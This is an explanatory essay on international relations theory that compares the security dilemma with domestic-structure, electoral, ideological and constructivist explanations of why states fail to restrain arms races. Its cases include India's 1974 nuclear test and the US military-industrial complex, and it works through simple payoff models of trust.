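# Domestic politics, bureaucracy and ideology as rivals to the security dilemma in explaining why states fail to act on global threats

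## The puzzle and the rival explanations

Some dangers threaten every state at once. Nuclear war and climate change are the standard examples, and advanced artificial intelligence is a newer one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI arms race could end with humanity losing control of the technology. Governments often admit such dangers in public and still do not act together against them. Scholars of international relations usually begin their explanation with anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that can enforce agreements between them. Under anarchy, steps that one state takes to protect itself can make others less safe, so states that want only security can end up as rivals. This is the security dilemma, the best-known explanation of why states fail to restrain themselves.

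The security dilemma is not the only explanation for why states fail to act on global threats. Some scholars trace the failure to defence industries and government agencies, to elections, to the rules for ratifying treaties, or to ideology. Others argue that enmity between states is socially created and not a necessary result of anarchy. The choice of explanation matters for policy because a treaty with good inspections may end distrust but do nothing about an arms lobby.

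### Sears and the failure to protect humanity

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, asked in his 2023 doctoral dissertation why states fail to muster the will and resources to neutralize the growing number of human-made threats that could bring down civilization or cause human extinction. He was asking about extraordinary action. States hold conferences on all of these dangers, but they rarely accept sacrifices or limits on their freedom like those they accept in wartime.

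Sears took his vocabulary from securitization theory. Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts extraordinary measures. It requires a speaker with the standing to make the claim, a "referent object" whose survival is supposedly at stake, and an audience that agrees. The theory treats the claim as a speech act, meaning that saying it performs an action. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* gives the standard comparisons of placing a bet and naming a ship. Gideon Futerman's essay *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024), which applies Sears's work to AI policy, compares two harms. If a coal plant near a border killed ten people a year in the neighbouring country through air pollution, nobody would expect that country to bomb the plant. If a missile from the same side of the border killed five, the country would seriously consider bombing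 the launch site. The number of deaths cannot explain the difference, so it must come from how people classify the two harms.

Most securitization happens between states. Buzan and Wæver (2009) argue in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* that this is because states and similar groups can easily cast each other as threats, and because it is hard to find an audience for claims made on behalf of individuals or the whole world. They proposed the term macrosecuritization for securitization on behalf of something larger than a state, such as the West, socialism or humanity.

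Sears uses "macrosecuritization failure" to describe cases where someone with a reasonable claim to be heard presents a danger as a threat to humanity's existence and offers a way out, but states do too little to reduce it. Sears examined ten cases, including the attempt to put atomic energy under international control in the 1940s, biological weapons, the ozone hole, global warming, biodiversity loss and AI. Efforts on ozone, nuclear non-proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter (the prospect that smoke from burning cities would chill the planet) at least partly succeeded. In the serious failures, Sears found that a story about protecting humanity through mutual restraint competed with one about protecting the nation through strength against a rival. In the 1940s the great powers came to fear losing an arms race more than they feared the weapons, and the attempt at international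 control collapsed. Sears concluded that the outcome depends on whether the great powers reach consensus or act as rivals, since no world authority could speak for humanity in their place. The same two stories now compete over AI. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 25 statements by government agencies, technical bodies and the media, found a tension between treating AI as a matter of national security and treating it as a risk to everyone.

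If consensus means that the great powers agree a danger demands extraordinary measures, then consensus is already most of the way to success, and it is no surprise to find the two together. General hostility does not rule out agreement, since Washington and Moscow agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, in the middle of the Cold War. Sears's finding therefore holds only if rivalry means rivalry over the issue at hand, which is harder to measure separately from the result.

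Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, worry about who gets to speak for humanity. They argue that the language of security grew up around the sovereign state, and that a powerful state or a security elite could use "humanity" as cover for its own interests. They are mainly concerned with the dangers of appeals to humanity that succeed, but their argument also suggests that such appeals can fail because a government will reject one it suspects of serving a rival's interests. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* relies less on rivalry to explain failure. It examines the atomic energy talks of the 1940s and the climate talks of 1987–1992, and argues that the state system inclines policymakers to "eternalize" such dangers, meaning that they come to see nuclear weapons or a warming climate as something humanity can live with indefinitely.

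Even if Sears is right about rivalry, we still have to explain what causes it. Sears named three conditions that make great powers more likely to adopt the national story: an unstable distribution of power between states, domestic actors with the influence and the interest to promote that story, and leaders who already see the other side as the greater threat. Each condition has its own literature, in which scholars treat it as the main cause.

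### The candidates

In a security dilemma, two governments that would both prefer restraint can fail to achieve it because neither can be sure the other will hold back. The remedy is inspection and reassurance.

According to the domestic-structure explanation, industries, agencies and politics inside each state drive its arms programmes. Laboratories, armed services and contractors gain from a weapon whether or not the country does. They bargain with one another over policy (bureaucratic politics) and may back each other's projects (logrolling), which can produce a larger total arms programme than any one of them wanted.

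Elections also give politicians a motive for threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as greater than the available evidence supports. A politician may lose office for playing down a threat that turns out to be serious, but is seldom punished for exaggerating one.

Ratification can stop an agreement even between governments that fully trust each other. In Robert Putnam's model of the two-level game, a government bargains abroad and must also win approval for the result at home. The agreements that would pass at home make up its win-set, and if two countries' win-sets do not overlap, no treaty between them is possible.

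Ideological explanations start from what governments believe about how societies should be run, and whom they see as enemies because of those beliefs. Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, makes the evolutionary argument that competition favours states with expansionist institutions and ideologies, so the states that become and remain great powers tend to behave as if they sought influence, often at the expense of their own security.

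Constructivists argue that shared ideas and interaction form states' interests and enmities, so anarchy alone does not explain them. A related argument, made by Lewis Jones (2025) in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, is that the routines of nuclear deterrence give states ontological security internationally, meaning a stable sense of who they are. This would help explain why states keep up a practice that could destroy them.

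These explanations are sometimes too easy to combine. Realists, who explain world politics by competition under anarchy, often turn to domestic causes when a state behaves recklessly. Rendall notes that Jack Snyder and Christopher Layne blame interest groups and misguided ideology, that Stephen Van Evera blames militarism and extreme nationalism, and that critics call such additions ad hoc. Researchers need a rule for deciding when a domestic cause helps explain a state's behavior.

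James Fearon proposed a test for domestic explanations in "Domestic Politics, Foreign Policy, and Theories of International Relations" (1998). Every foreign policy passes through some domestic process, so the presence of lobbyists or elections is weak evidence that domestic politics explains the policy. Fearon's test is to imagine the state as a single rational actor pursuing its interest in the same international situation. If that actor would have chosen the same policy, domestic politics only transmitted outside pressure. If the actual policy serves the state's interest less well because of how domestic groups interacted, the explanation is domestic. Ideology fits better under Fearon's looser definition, in which differences in institutions, culture or leaders' aims that are unrelated to relative power lead states to different policies.

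The test is clear in principle but hard to apply, because it requires knowing what the imaginary unified state would have done. When a threat is uncertain, many policies can seem reasonable. Constructivists would add that a state's "interest" itself needs explaining.

### India's bomb, explained three ways

India set off a nuclear device on 18 May 1974 and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, Sagan (1996) set out three models of why governments seek or forgo the bomb: security against foreign threats, the interests of domestic groups and politicians, and norms that make having or renouncing the bomb a symbol of a state's modernity and identity.

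According to the security account, India had to develop a nuclear bomb because it had fought a war with China in 1962 and China tested a bomb in 1964. On this view, India's own test came ten years later because research and development took that long. The same account treats India's later choice to keep the materials for an arsenal without deploying one as a clever way to deter China without provoking its other neighbours.

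Sagan's objection starts with the ten-year delay. American intelligence estimated in 1963 that India could test within four or five years, and in 1965 that it needed only one to three more. On the security model, a frightened government with that capacity should have started a crash programme or sought protection from a nuclear power. Sagan found no evidence of a crash programme, and Indian officials did not seek protection consistently. They rejected bilateral guarantees as incompatible with non-alignment, refused to consider foreign bases, and publicly doubted that any guarantee would be credible. On that model, such doubt was a reason for India to build its own bomb faster.

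After the Chinese test, Indian leaders and scientists argued for years over whether to build a bomb. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri opposed one, partly because of its estimated cost of $42–84 million. Homi Bhabha, head of the Atomic Energy Commission, lobbied for one and claimed that India could have a bomb in 18 months and fifty of them for under $21 million. His figure left out the reactors, the separation plants and the cost of taking scientists off other work. Shastri compromised on a secret project that would allow a "peaceful" explosion within six months of a political decision. Bhabha's successor, Vikram Sarabhai, opposed nuclear explosives of any kind and stopped the project. After Sarabhai died in 1971, the scientists who wanted a bomb allied with the defence laboratories, whose help they needed to make the explosive lenses, and took their case to Prime Minister Indira Gandhi.

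Gandhi decided on the test with a few personal advisers and scientists. Nobody asked the armed services how a nuclear weapon would affect their war plans. The defence minister reportedly learned of the test ten days beforehand and the foreign minister 48 hours before. No systematic programme of weapons or further tests followed, and the government was unprepared when Canada immediately cut off nuclear assistance. It is hard to see why a government building a deterrent would leave out the people who would have to use it, though secrecy might explain why so few people were involved.

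The test brought Gandhi large political gains at home. Her support had sunk to a record low amid recession and riots, and the test came during a crackdown on striking railway workers. In a poll that June, 91 percent of literate adults knew of the explosion, and 90 percent of those were proud of it. Support for Gandhi rose by a third within a month, which the polling institute credited to both the test and her handling of the strike. These gains are only weak evidence of her motives. She later denied any domestic motive, while granting that the test "would have been useful for elections." Sagan concedes that there is no firm evidence of her reasons, since she asked no questions and gave no explanation at the decisive meetings in early 1974.

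Sagan applied the norms model to other countries. France built a bomb while West Germany, Italy, Sweden and others under a comparable Soviet threat did not, and Sagan attributes the difference largely to French leaders' wish to be seen again as a great power. Ukraine gave up the weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union partly because the Non-Proliferation Treaty had by then made renouncing nuclear weapons the respectable course. Drexel's *How Competing Hindu Theologies Drove India's Nuclear Decision Making* offers a similar explanation for India. The US secretary of state, Dean Rusk, privately thought the imbalance with China should compel India to arm, Indian scientists were pressing for a bomb, and a 1971 poll found 63 percent of Indians in favour. Drexel attributes much of India's delay, and the half-heartedness of its 1974 test, to Mohandas Gandhi's legacy of nonviolence.

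That 1971 poll is hard to reconcile with a simple electoral explanation, because a test would already have been popular three years before India conducted one. A defender can reply that Indira Gandhi didn't need the popularity in 1971, when she won a landslide election and a war against Pakistan. The war is also a problem for the security model, because India waited ten years after China's test, then tested less than three years after defeating and dismembering Pakistan, its other main rival. Norms can account for India's hesitation and for the word "peaceful", but this explanation is rather flexible, since it attributes the delay to nonviolence and the test to national pride without predicting the year.

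Fearon's test gives a mixed result for India. The delay might have suited a unified state quite well, since Shastri's compromise kept open the option of a bomb at low cost and without a race. The nuclear test is harder to explain as such a state's choice, because the government had done so little to plan for the bomb's military use or the diplomatic consequences. Most likely, China's bomb made India consider building its own, and Indian politics determined when it tested one.

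India is also the case Sagan thought best fitted the domestic model. He accepts that the security model explains more decisions to build nuclear weapons than any other model, but warns that much of the evidence for it is weak because analysts start from a decision and work backwards to the threat that "must" have caused it. Domestic explanations are open to the same mistake, since most governments are in some trouble at home most of the time.

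A better test is a case in which one condition changes and the others do not. Argentina and Brazil gave up their nuclear programmes after civilian governments came to power with the support of banks and exporters. Sagan points out that the threats facing them had not fallen, and that Argentina had just lost a war to nuclear-armed Britain, so the change of coalition is the better explanation. South Africa is a less clear case because threat and politics changed almost together, and either could explain the result. The fighting in Angola was winding down and the Cold War was ending, but F. W. de Klerk asked for a report on dismantling the country's six bombs in September 1989, when he became president and two months before the Berlin Wall fell. His government later burned the programme's records, which Sagan takes as a sign that it feared leaving the weapons to the African National Congress.

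| Explanation | If the outside threat disappears | If trust between the states rises | If the domestic coalition changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security dilemma | Restraint follows | Restraint follows, as far as each side can check on the other | Little changes |
| Industries and agencies | Programmes continue under new justifications | Little changes | Restraint follows if the programmes' backers lose power |
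| Electoral incentives | Politicians look for another danger | Little changes unless voters share the trust | Policy softens if the new coalition gains nothing from alarm |
| Ratification | Governments agree more easily, but a treaty can still fail at home | The same | Treaties pass or fail with whoever can block them |
| Ideology | Hostility lasts as long as the beliefs do | Trust is fragile while the beliefs conflict | Rivalry fades if the new leaders believe something else |
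| Constructivism | Enmity can outlive the threat | Interests themselves change, and restraint lasts | Rivalry fades if new leaders treat the other side differently and it responds |

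## The security dilemma: how distrust alone can block restraint

The modern argument that distrust can turn peaceful states into rivals dates from the early Cold War, when the political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Herz applied it to any groups that live side by side under anarchy, not only states. He thought the resulting competition for power had occurred in most periods of known history and that the nuclear standoff of 1950 was only an extreme case.

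The Cambridge historian Herbert Butterfield developed a very similar idea at the same time but put more emphasis on psychology. According to Booth and Wheeler's *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (2008), Butterfield thought that people who know their own motives are peaceful cannot understand how anyone else could find them threatening. He called the result "Hobbesian fear", after Thomas Hobbes, who described life without government as a war of all against all, and he did not think statesmen could overcome it. Herz disagreed, according to *To put oneself into the other fellow's place*, an article about him, and hoped leaders could learn to see a situation from the other side's position.

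### The spiral

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis turned the idea into a theory of when the dilemma is severe and when it is mild. He began with anarchy, under which a government that has restrained itself can rely only on its own defences if others break their word.

That would matter less if governments could reliably read each other's intentions, but rivals keep secrets and sometimes lie. Even if a government knew exactly what a rival wants today, it could not be sure what the rival will want later, because no government can bind its successors. A peaceful neighbour may have a different leader in ten years, and that leader will still have the weapons.

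Governments arm as a precaution, but most weapons that protect one state can also threaten another. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Jervis thought Grey was half right. Germany did build its navy against Britain, but the British overlooked how threatening their own navy looked to Germany, whose colonies and overseas trade it could seize in any quarrel. In a more recent example from Booth and Wheeler, the administration of George W. Bush presented missile defence as protection against Iran and North Korea. Critics in countries that American missiles could reach pointed out that a shield is also useful to a state that plans to strike first.

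The rival then arms in response. A government that is sure of its own good intentions, and assumes everyone else can see them, will find no innocent explanation for this. In 1949 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told a Senate committee that the treaty founding NATO was aimed solely at armed aggression. Any nation that thought the treaty was directed against it, he said, should remember the Biblical saying that the guilty flee when nobody is chasing them. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty was itself evidence of Soviet aggressiveness. If both sides reason this way, each ends up with more weapons and a worse opinion of the other.

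### How much trust restraint requires

Jervis illustrated the choice with Rousseau's stag hunt. A group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one may still chase the rabbit because he expects someone else to. For states, the best outcome is mutual restraint, followed by being the only one armed, then an arms race, and finally being disarmed while the other side arms.

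Officials do sometimes think this way. Jervis found a 1903 British memorandum in which W. G. Nicholson ranked the outcomes of building or not building a railway near the Persian-Afghan border, depending on what Russia did. Nicholson concluded that Britain should build, and he never mentioned the possibility that neither side would.

Numbers make the problem clearer. Suppose the outcomes are worth this much to a government:

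| | The other side restrains itself | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| We restrain ourselves | 4 | 0 |
| We race | 3 | 2 |

If the other side restrains itself with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, so *p* must exceed 2/3. A government that puts the probability at 60 percent will race, even though it prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome and thinks its rival will probably hold back.

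Now suppose that being caught unarmed would be a catastrophe, worth −4 instead of 0. Restraint is then worth 4*p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 8*p* − 4, and *p* must exceed 6/7, about 86 percent, for restraint to be the better choice. Restraint now requires more trust, even though nobody has become more aggressive or less honest.

Jervis thought this fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. It was the crux of the American argument over whether to rush development of the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union gained a lead. Advocates replied that if the Russians got the hydrogen bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain." Two people who agreed about Soviet intentions could still have taken opposite sides.

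The threshold also shows how two peaceful governments can end up racing. Suppose each sees an 80 percent chance that the other wants only security and a 20 percent chance that it is "greedy", Charles Glaser's term for a state that wants to expand for reasons other than safety. A greedy state will race whatever happens. If peaceful governments always held back, an 80 percent chance would meet the lower threshold but not the higher one. Even at the lower threshold, each side must also believe that a peaceful rival will hold back. The chance that the rival is peaceful, multiplied by the chance that a peaceful rival holds back, must exceed 2/3, so the second chance must be above 83 percent. A peaceful government can therefore start to race because it fears that a peaceful rival will race out of fear.

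This still doesn't explain why distrust should grow. Jervis suggested in his earlier work that governments unable to read each other's motives tend to assume the worst. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, objected that this would be faulty reasoning, since a government that has learned nothing new about its rival has no reason to change its opinion. Drawing on work by Andrew Kydd, he argued that an arms purchase carries information if the buyer might already feel safe, because a safe state that wants nothing more doesn't need extra weapons.

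Suppose the government that sees a 20 percent chance of greed thinks a greedy rival would certainly buy more arms. It thinks a peaceful rival would buy them only if it felt unsafe, which seems about 50 percent likely. Out of 100 such rivals, 20 greedy ones and 40 peaceful ones would buy. If the rival buys, the chance that it is greedy therefore rises from one in five to one in three. The chance that the rival will show restraint is then at most two in three, which is no longer enough to make the government's own restraint worthwhile. Neither side has reasoned badly, and the rival may have bought arms only out of fear. This is probably the best reply to the suspicion that the spiral depends on foolish leaders, though misjudgements like Acheson's will make it worse.

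Inspection lowers the level of trust a government needs before it will show restraint, because early warning of a rival's cheating limits the damage. Dividing a large bargain into small steps has a similar effect, because neither side can lose much on any one of them. Jervis warned that even perfect inspection cannot show what a rival will want later, but it does give a government time to respond.

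### Offence and defence

Anarchy is constant, so it cannot explain why some rivals enter arms races and others don't. Jervis explained the difference by two conditions that vary: whether attack is easier than defence, and whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

To judge whether attack or defence has the advantage, Jervis asked whether a state must spend more than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. If it must, a rival's arms buildup is hard to answer without a larger one. He also asked whether a state with given forces does better by striking first or by waiting. If striking first is better, a crisis can turn into a war that neither side wanted.

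An advantage for defence lowers the trust threshold, because a state that has held back too long can still protect itself. If the payoff for being caught out rises from 0 to 1, the threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Superior forces are also less useful against a strong defence, and if this reduces the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 2, the threshold falls further, to 1/3. An advantage for offence raises the threshold. If being caught out has the catastrophic payoff of −4, and easier conquest raises the payoff for racing alone to 3.5, restraint requires a probability above 12/13, or about 92 percent.

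If conquest is so profitable that a state would rather race while its rival holds back than have both show restraint, no amount of trust is enough to prevent a race. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and in a single round the only rational choice is to race. Repeated rounds can make restraint rational, because cheating now puts later cooperation at risk. Glaser notes that a state facing a greedy rival can have these preferences without being greedy itself, since taking territory may help protect what it already has.

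Being able to tell offence from defence mainly affects how much states trust each other, and only indirectly how much trust they need before they will show restraint. A government that builds fixed forts and no mobile artillery gives its neighbours good reason to think it doesn't plan to attack. The forts don't threaten them either, so they have no need to respond. If the government later changes course, they will see the new weapons coming, and that warning also reduces the trust they need for restraint.

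| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive arms look alike | Restraint needs a great deal of trust, and neither side can prove its good faith. Europe before 1914 came close to this. | Restraint needs less trust, but doubts about motives remain. Jervis thought that this came closest to most periods of history. |
| Offensive and defensive arms look different | Peaceful states can recognize each other, but aggression can still pay. | Peaceful states can recognize each other and can afford to wait. |

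The naval treaties of the 1920s were meant to move the United States and Japan towards the safest of these situations. The United States could not defend the Philippines without threatening Japan's home waters. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States promised not to fortify its Pacific islands. As a result, Japan's fleet was too small to win far from home, and the American fleet would have had to cross the ocean without strong bases. Jervis considered the arrangement a success, at least for a time.

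No defence against nuclear weapons works, but if each side can retaliate after absorbing an attack, neither gains by striking first, and the effect resembles a strong advantage for defence. Land-based missiles can destroy other land-based missiles, so each side has to watch the other's total. Missiles on submarines are of little use against other submarines, so in principle one side could ignore how many the other built. Jervis conceded that this does not hold if leaders believe larger numbers bring political influence.

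Delegates to the interwar disarmament conferences spent much of their time trying to separate offensive from defensive weapons, with little success. Defences can help an attacker. Egypt could attack Israel in 1973 only because its anti-aircraft missiles covered the battlefield. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would see that France could no longer come to their aid. Peaceful states may also want offensive weapons, for instance to honour a promise to an ally. Jervis replied that although the line is blurred, people can still see that some weapons fall well to one side of it.

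The historical evidence poses a more serious problem for the idea of an offence-defence balance. Glaser cites James Fearon's argument that the frequency of war across broad historical periods contradicts the standard predictions. Defenders of the theory can answer that beliefs about the balance matter more than the balance itself. European leaders before 1914 expected a short war that would reward the attacker, and machine guns and trenches proved them wrong. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because historians would have to establish what leaders believed about attack and defence before a crisis rather than infer it from the war that followed.

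### When reassurance cannot work

In the cases discussed so far, mutual restraint has been the best outcome for both sides. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis (2001) described a harder case, the "deep" security dilemma. Both sides would give up the chance to expand if they could be secure, but no available arrangement can make both feel secure. The cause may be technology, events that neither side controls, fear that the other's relative power is growing, or how much safety each demands. For example, if each government feels safe only with the larger army, they cannot both feel safe, even if security is all they want.

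In the payoff example, this makes mutual restraint worth less than 4. If restraint leaves a government so anxious that its value falls to 3, the government does at least as well by racing, even when it is certain that the other side will hold back. Inspectors could then remove every doubt about the rival's conduct without producing restraint. Jervis concluded that states in a deep security dilemma have no opportunity for radically better relations, whereas states divided only by ordinary mistrust have one and miss it.

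Germany faced something of this dilemma before 1914. With hostile powers on both sides and too few troops to hold off both, even a contented Germany would have wanted the ability to defeat one of them quickly, but France and Russia could not safely allow it that ability. Jervis also blamed Germany's erratic conduct and its demand for more security than its geography permitted, but he doubted that wiser leaders could have made the country very secure without alarming its neighbours.

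### Telling fear from greed

Jervis's 2001 article also set out what historians should expect to find if a rivalry was a security dilemma. One or both sides would have deeply feared that the other was or would become aggressive. Each would have seen its own policy as protecting the status quo, regretted the conflict and welcomed steps to calm it. Neither would have seized chances to expand unless it thought its safety depended on doing so. The two sides might have had real disputes, but the main obstacle to settling them would have been each side's fear of being exploited by the other. If the two governments could have read each other's archives at the time, much of the conflict would have disappeared.

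This standard is hard to meet. When Jervis himself applied it to the Cold War, he traced the root of the conflict to a clash of social systems. The standard is more useful than counting weapons because it identifies evidence that could prove the theory wrong. Private papers showing that leaders wanted to overturn the status quo for its own sake would count against the theory, even if those leaders sounded frightened in public.

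Much of the theory's appeal is that it can explain conflict without blaming either side. In his essay *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, Butterfield observed that one or two nineteenth-century writers had foretold the great wars of the twentieth without knowing which country would be the chief offender. A few lucky predictions prove little, but they illustrate the theory's claim that the situation can produce the conflict whoever is in charge. A "no fault" account should still be checked with some care because, as Jervis pointed out, it is also politically convenient, since former enemies can accept it without either admitting guilt.

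It is difficult to check whether distrust alone blocked restraint, because fear and greed can produce the same behaviour. For example, whether Nikita Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba in 1962 looks defensive or offensive depends on how far back one traces his motives. It looks defensive if his aim was to protect Cuba and the Soviet Union from American attack. It looks offensive if he also wanted to put pressure on the Western position in West Berlin, as the scholarship Jervis cites indicates. But Khrushchev cared about Berlin largely because he wanted to prop up East Germany and keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands, and those aims look defensive.

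A state can also be both greedy and insecure. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, criticized the usual choice between a frightened rival and an ambitious one for omitting this combination. The combination matters because the standard advice is to deter a greedy state, but threats against a merely frightened one are likely to feed the spiral. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, raises this problem about American policy towards China and Russia. Mistaking a greedy state for a frightened one can be worse. In the 1930s many British leaders believed that needless suspicion had helped cause the First World War, and they treated Hitler as a man whose limited grievances they could satisfy.

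An arms programme can have motives other than fear and greed. Glaser noted in 1992 that domestic politics could also produce weapons beyond what defence requires, which usually look like a sign of greed. Jervis had acknowledged in 1978 that cooperation becomes especially hard when a military-industrial complex makes arms valuable for their own sake. In the payoff example, domestic benefits need to add only one point to the value of racing, whatever the other side does, to make racing alone worth 4, the same as mutual restraint. Even a government that trusted its rival completely would then have no reason to prefer restraint.

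## Defence industries and government agencies as the source of rivalry

According to the domestic-structure explanation, the jobs, profits and military careers that arms programmes provide can keep a rivalry going even when the two governments could trust each other. In the payoff example, mutual restraint was worth 4 to a government, racing alone 3, a two-sided race 2 and being caught unarmed 0. Suppose that decision-makers also gain a private benefit, *b*, from racing, whatever the other side does. If the other side restrains itself with probability *p*, restraint is still worth 4*p*, but racing is now worth 2 + *p* + *b*. Restraint is the better choice only if *p* exceeds (2 + *b*)/3.

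With no private benefit the threshold is 2/3, as before. At *b* = 0.5 it rises to 5/6, so a government that is 75 percent sure of its rival will race instead of holding back. Above *b* = 1 it will race even against a rival it knows to be peaceful. If inspection gives early warning of cheating and raises the payoff for holding back while the rival races from 0 to 1, the threshold becomes (1 + *b*)/2, which is lower than before when *b* is small but no lower once *b* reaches 1.

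| Private benefit from racing | Trust needed for restraint | Trust needed with early warning of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 75% |
| 1 | Even certainty gives no reason to prefer restraint | The same |
| More than 1 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

When the private benefit is small, domestic interests and the security dilemma together explain rivalry, because domestic interests raise the amount of trust that restraint requires. When the benefit exceeds 1, distrust is no longer the obstacle, and a treaty will fail unless someone reduces the benefit, for instance by finding other work for the shipyards.

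The number *b* covers only what matters to the people who make the government's decision, so a company's profits are not automatically part of it. A domestic explanation therefore has to show how the gains of a company or an agency influence those people.

### The arms industry

President Dwight Eisenhower gave the best-known warning about this in his farewell address of 17 January 1961, when he cautioned against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought" by what he called the military-industrial complex. He said that the United States had no armaments industry until the Second World War but now had a permanent one, that three and a half million people worked directly in defence, and that the country spent more each year on military security than the net income of all its corporations.

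The full text, in the National Archives' *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*, is less hostile to the arms industry than the phrase "military-industrial complex" suggests. Eisenhower called the industry's development an "imperative need" and blamed the Soviet Union for making it necessary. "Sought or unsought" also allows for influence that nobody planned. Salisbury (2024), in *Beyond the Iron Triangle*, similarly argues that the complex has effects on national security that nobody in it intends or coordinates. She cites its waste and the gaps it leaves in military capability as evidence against a deliberate plan.

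The political scientist James Kurth (1984) tested strategic, bureaucratic, democratic and economic explanations against the major weapons decisions of the Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon administrations in *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do*. He looked for the industry's influence in the pattern of weapons contracts, and his own economic explanation centred on a "follow-on imperative". When a large production line is about to run out of work, the government gives it a new contract, often for a successor to the weapon it already makes. He added a "bail-out imperative", by which the government helps a contractor in financial trouble.

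The F-111 fighter-bomber seems to fit both. General Dynamics delivered the last of its B-58 bombers from Fort Worth in the autumn of 1962, and had recently lost a lot of money on civilian airliners. That November the Pentagon chose the company to build the F-111, although the military's own evaluators preferred Boeing's design. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara instead justified the choice by saying that the Air Force and Navy versions of the General Dynamics aircraft would have more parts in common.

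Timing alone is weak evidence that a contract was meant to save a production line. The Pentagon buys large weapons often and few plants can build them, so some contracts will arrive just as a line empties even if nobody is trying to save it. A government indifferent to the company might also keep the line open, because a skilled workforce is hard to reassemble. Advocates of higher military spending make this argument. The Heritage Foundation's *Maintaining the Superiority of America's Defense Industrial Base* treats decisions about what the military buys as a main factor in whether the United States will still have military primacy in ten years. In a dangerous period, the unified state in Fearon's test might well keep the line open for the same reason.

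Kurth also found an important decision that his theory did not explain. In the 1960s the United States began developing MIRVs, sets of warheads that one missile carries to separate targets. Kurth thought strategic and bureaucratic explanations were more plausible for this decision, and concluded that no single theory accounts for weapons procurement. The follow-on pattern better explains which company gets the work, and when, than why a country wants a new kind of weapon.

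Contractors can also gain influence through Congress by placing work in many legislators' districts. The F-35 fighter has parts from 48 American states, according to Government Executive. But studies of whether legislators' votes follow local contracts give mixed results. In *The ABM Issue in the Senate, 1968–1970*, Robert Bernstein and William Anthony (1974) found that senators' general ideology predicted their votes on missile defence much better than the economic benefits their states could expect. In *The American Warfare State*, Rebecca Thorpe (2014) found more support for military spending among members of Congress whose districts depended heavily on the defence industry and had little other industry.

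These findings may be compatible. Bernstein and Anthony studied one weapon over three years, but an area that has depended on military work for decades may elect people who favour a strong defence. Their ideology would then predict their votes even though the contracts had helped to put them in office. The effect of contracts is also hard to detect by comparing states when nearly every state has some.

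Local interests are easier to see in decisions about where defence money goes. Members of Congress protected their local military bases so effectively that in 1988 Congress handed the choice of closures to an independent commission. Congress had to accept or reject the commission's list as a whole, which kept members from trading favours base by base. But a legislator who fights for a local base may have no view on whether the country should take part in an arms race.

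Realists object more generally that industries win large budgets only when a threat is credible. CSBA's *The US Defense Industrial Base* attributes the permanent arms industry to the onset of the Cold War and North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Cold War Resartus* disputes that the industry grew only in response to the Soviet threat, citing what the industry's founders were already saying in 1943. But industrialists who want orders do not always get them. American military spending fell by about nine-tenths in the three years after 1945, when aircraft makers badly needed work, and more than tripled after the North Korean invasion.

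Later cuts also support the realists. Hot Air's *Trump, Ike, and the myth of the military-industrial complex* (2020), originally a newspaper column, notes that Congress sharply reduced defence budgets after the Vietnam War and again after the Cold War, despite the pleas of the Pentagon and contractors. It quotes a former Senate staff director who counted 107 major defence firms at the end of the Cold War and five by the end of the 1990s. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the number of American companies making fixed-wing combat aircraft fell from nine to three.

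Many of those firms merged, so the numbers overstate how many production lines closed. The causes are also disputed. War on the Rocks recounts that at a 1993 dinner, known in the industry as the "Last Supper", the Pentagon's William Perry told executives there would not be enough demand to keep all of them in business. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (2025) argues that the usual story gives too much weight to particular decisions and too little to other trends. Whatever the causes, the contractors could not prevent the cuts.

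Realists object that private interests can profit only in proportion to the danger. In that case, *b* equals *k*(1 − *p*), where *k* is what those interests would gain if the other side were certain to race, and the trust threshold is (2 + *k*)/(3 + *k*). The threshold is 3/4 when *k* is 1 and 5/6 when *k* is 3, but it never reaches 1, however large *k* becomes. So if the realists are right, enough trust will always restore restraint. The domestic-structure explanation holds only if private interests still benefit when the danger fades, or can make a fading danger look real.

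### Coalitions and strategic myths

Jack Snyder's *Myths of Empire* (1991) uses interest groups to explain why great powers so often expand until they have exhausted themselves or united their neighbours against them. Snyder argues that the benefits of a fleet or a colony go to a few groups, who have every reason to organize. The public bears the costs, but each person's share is so small that few people will organize to oppose it.

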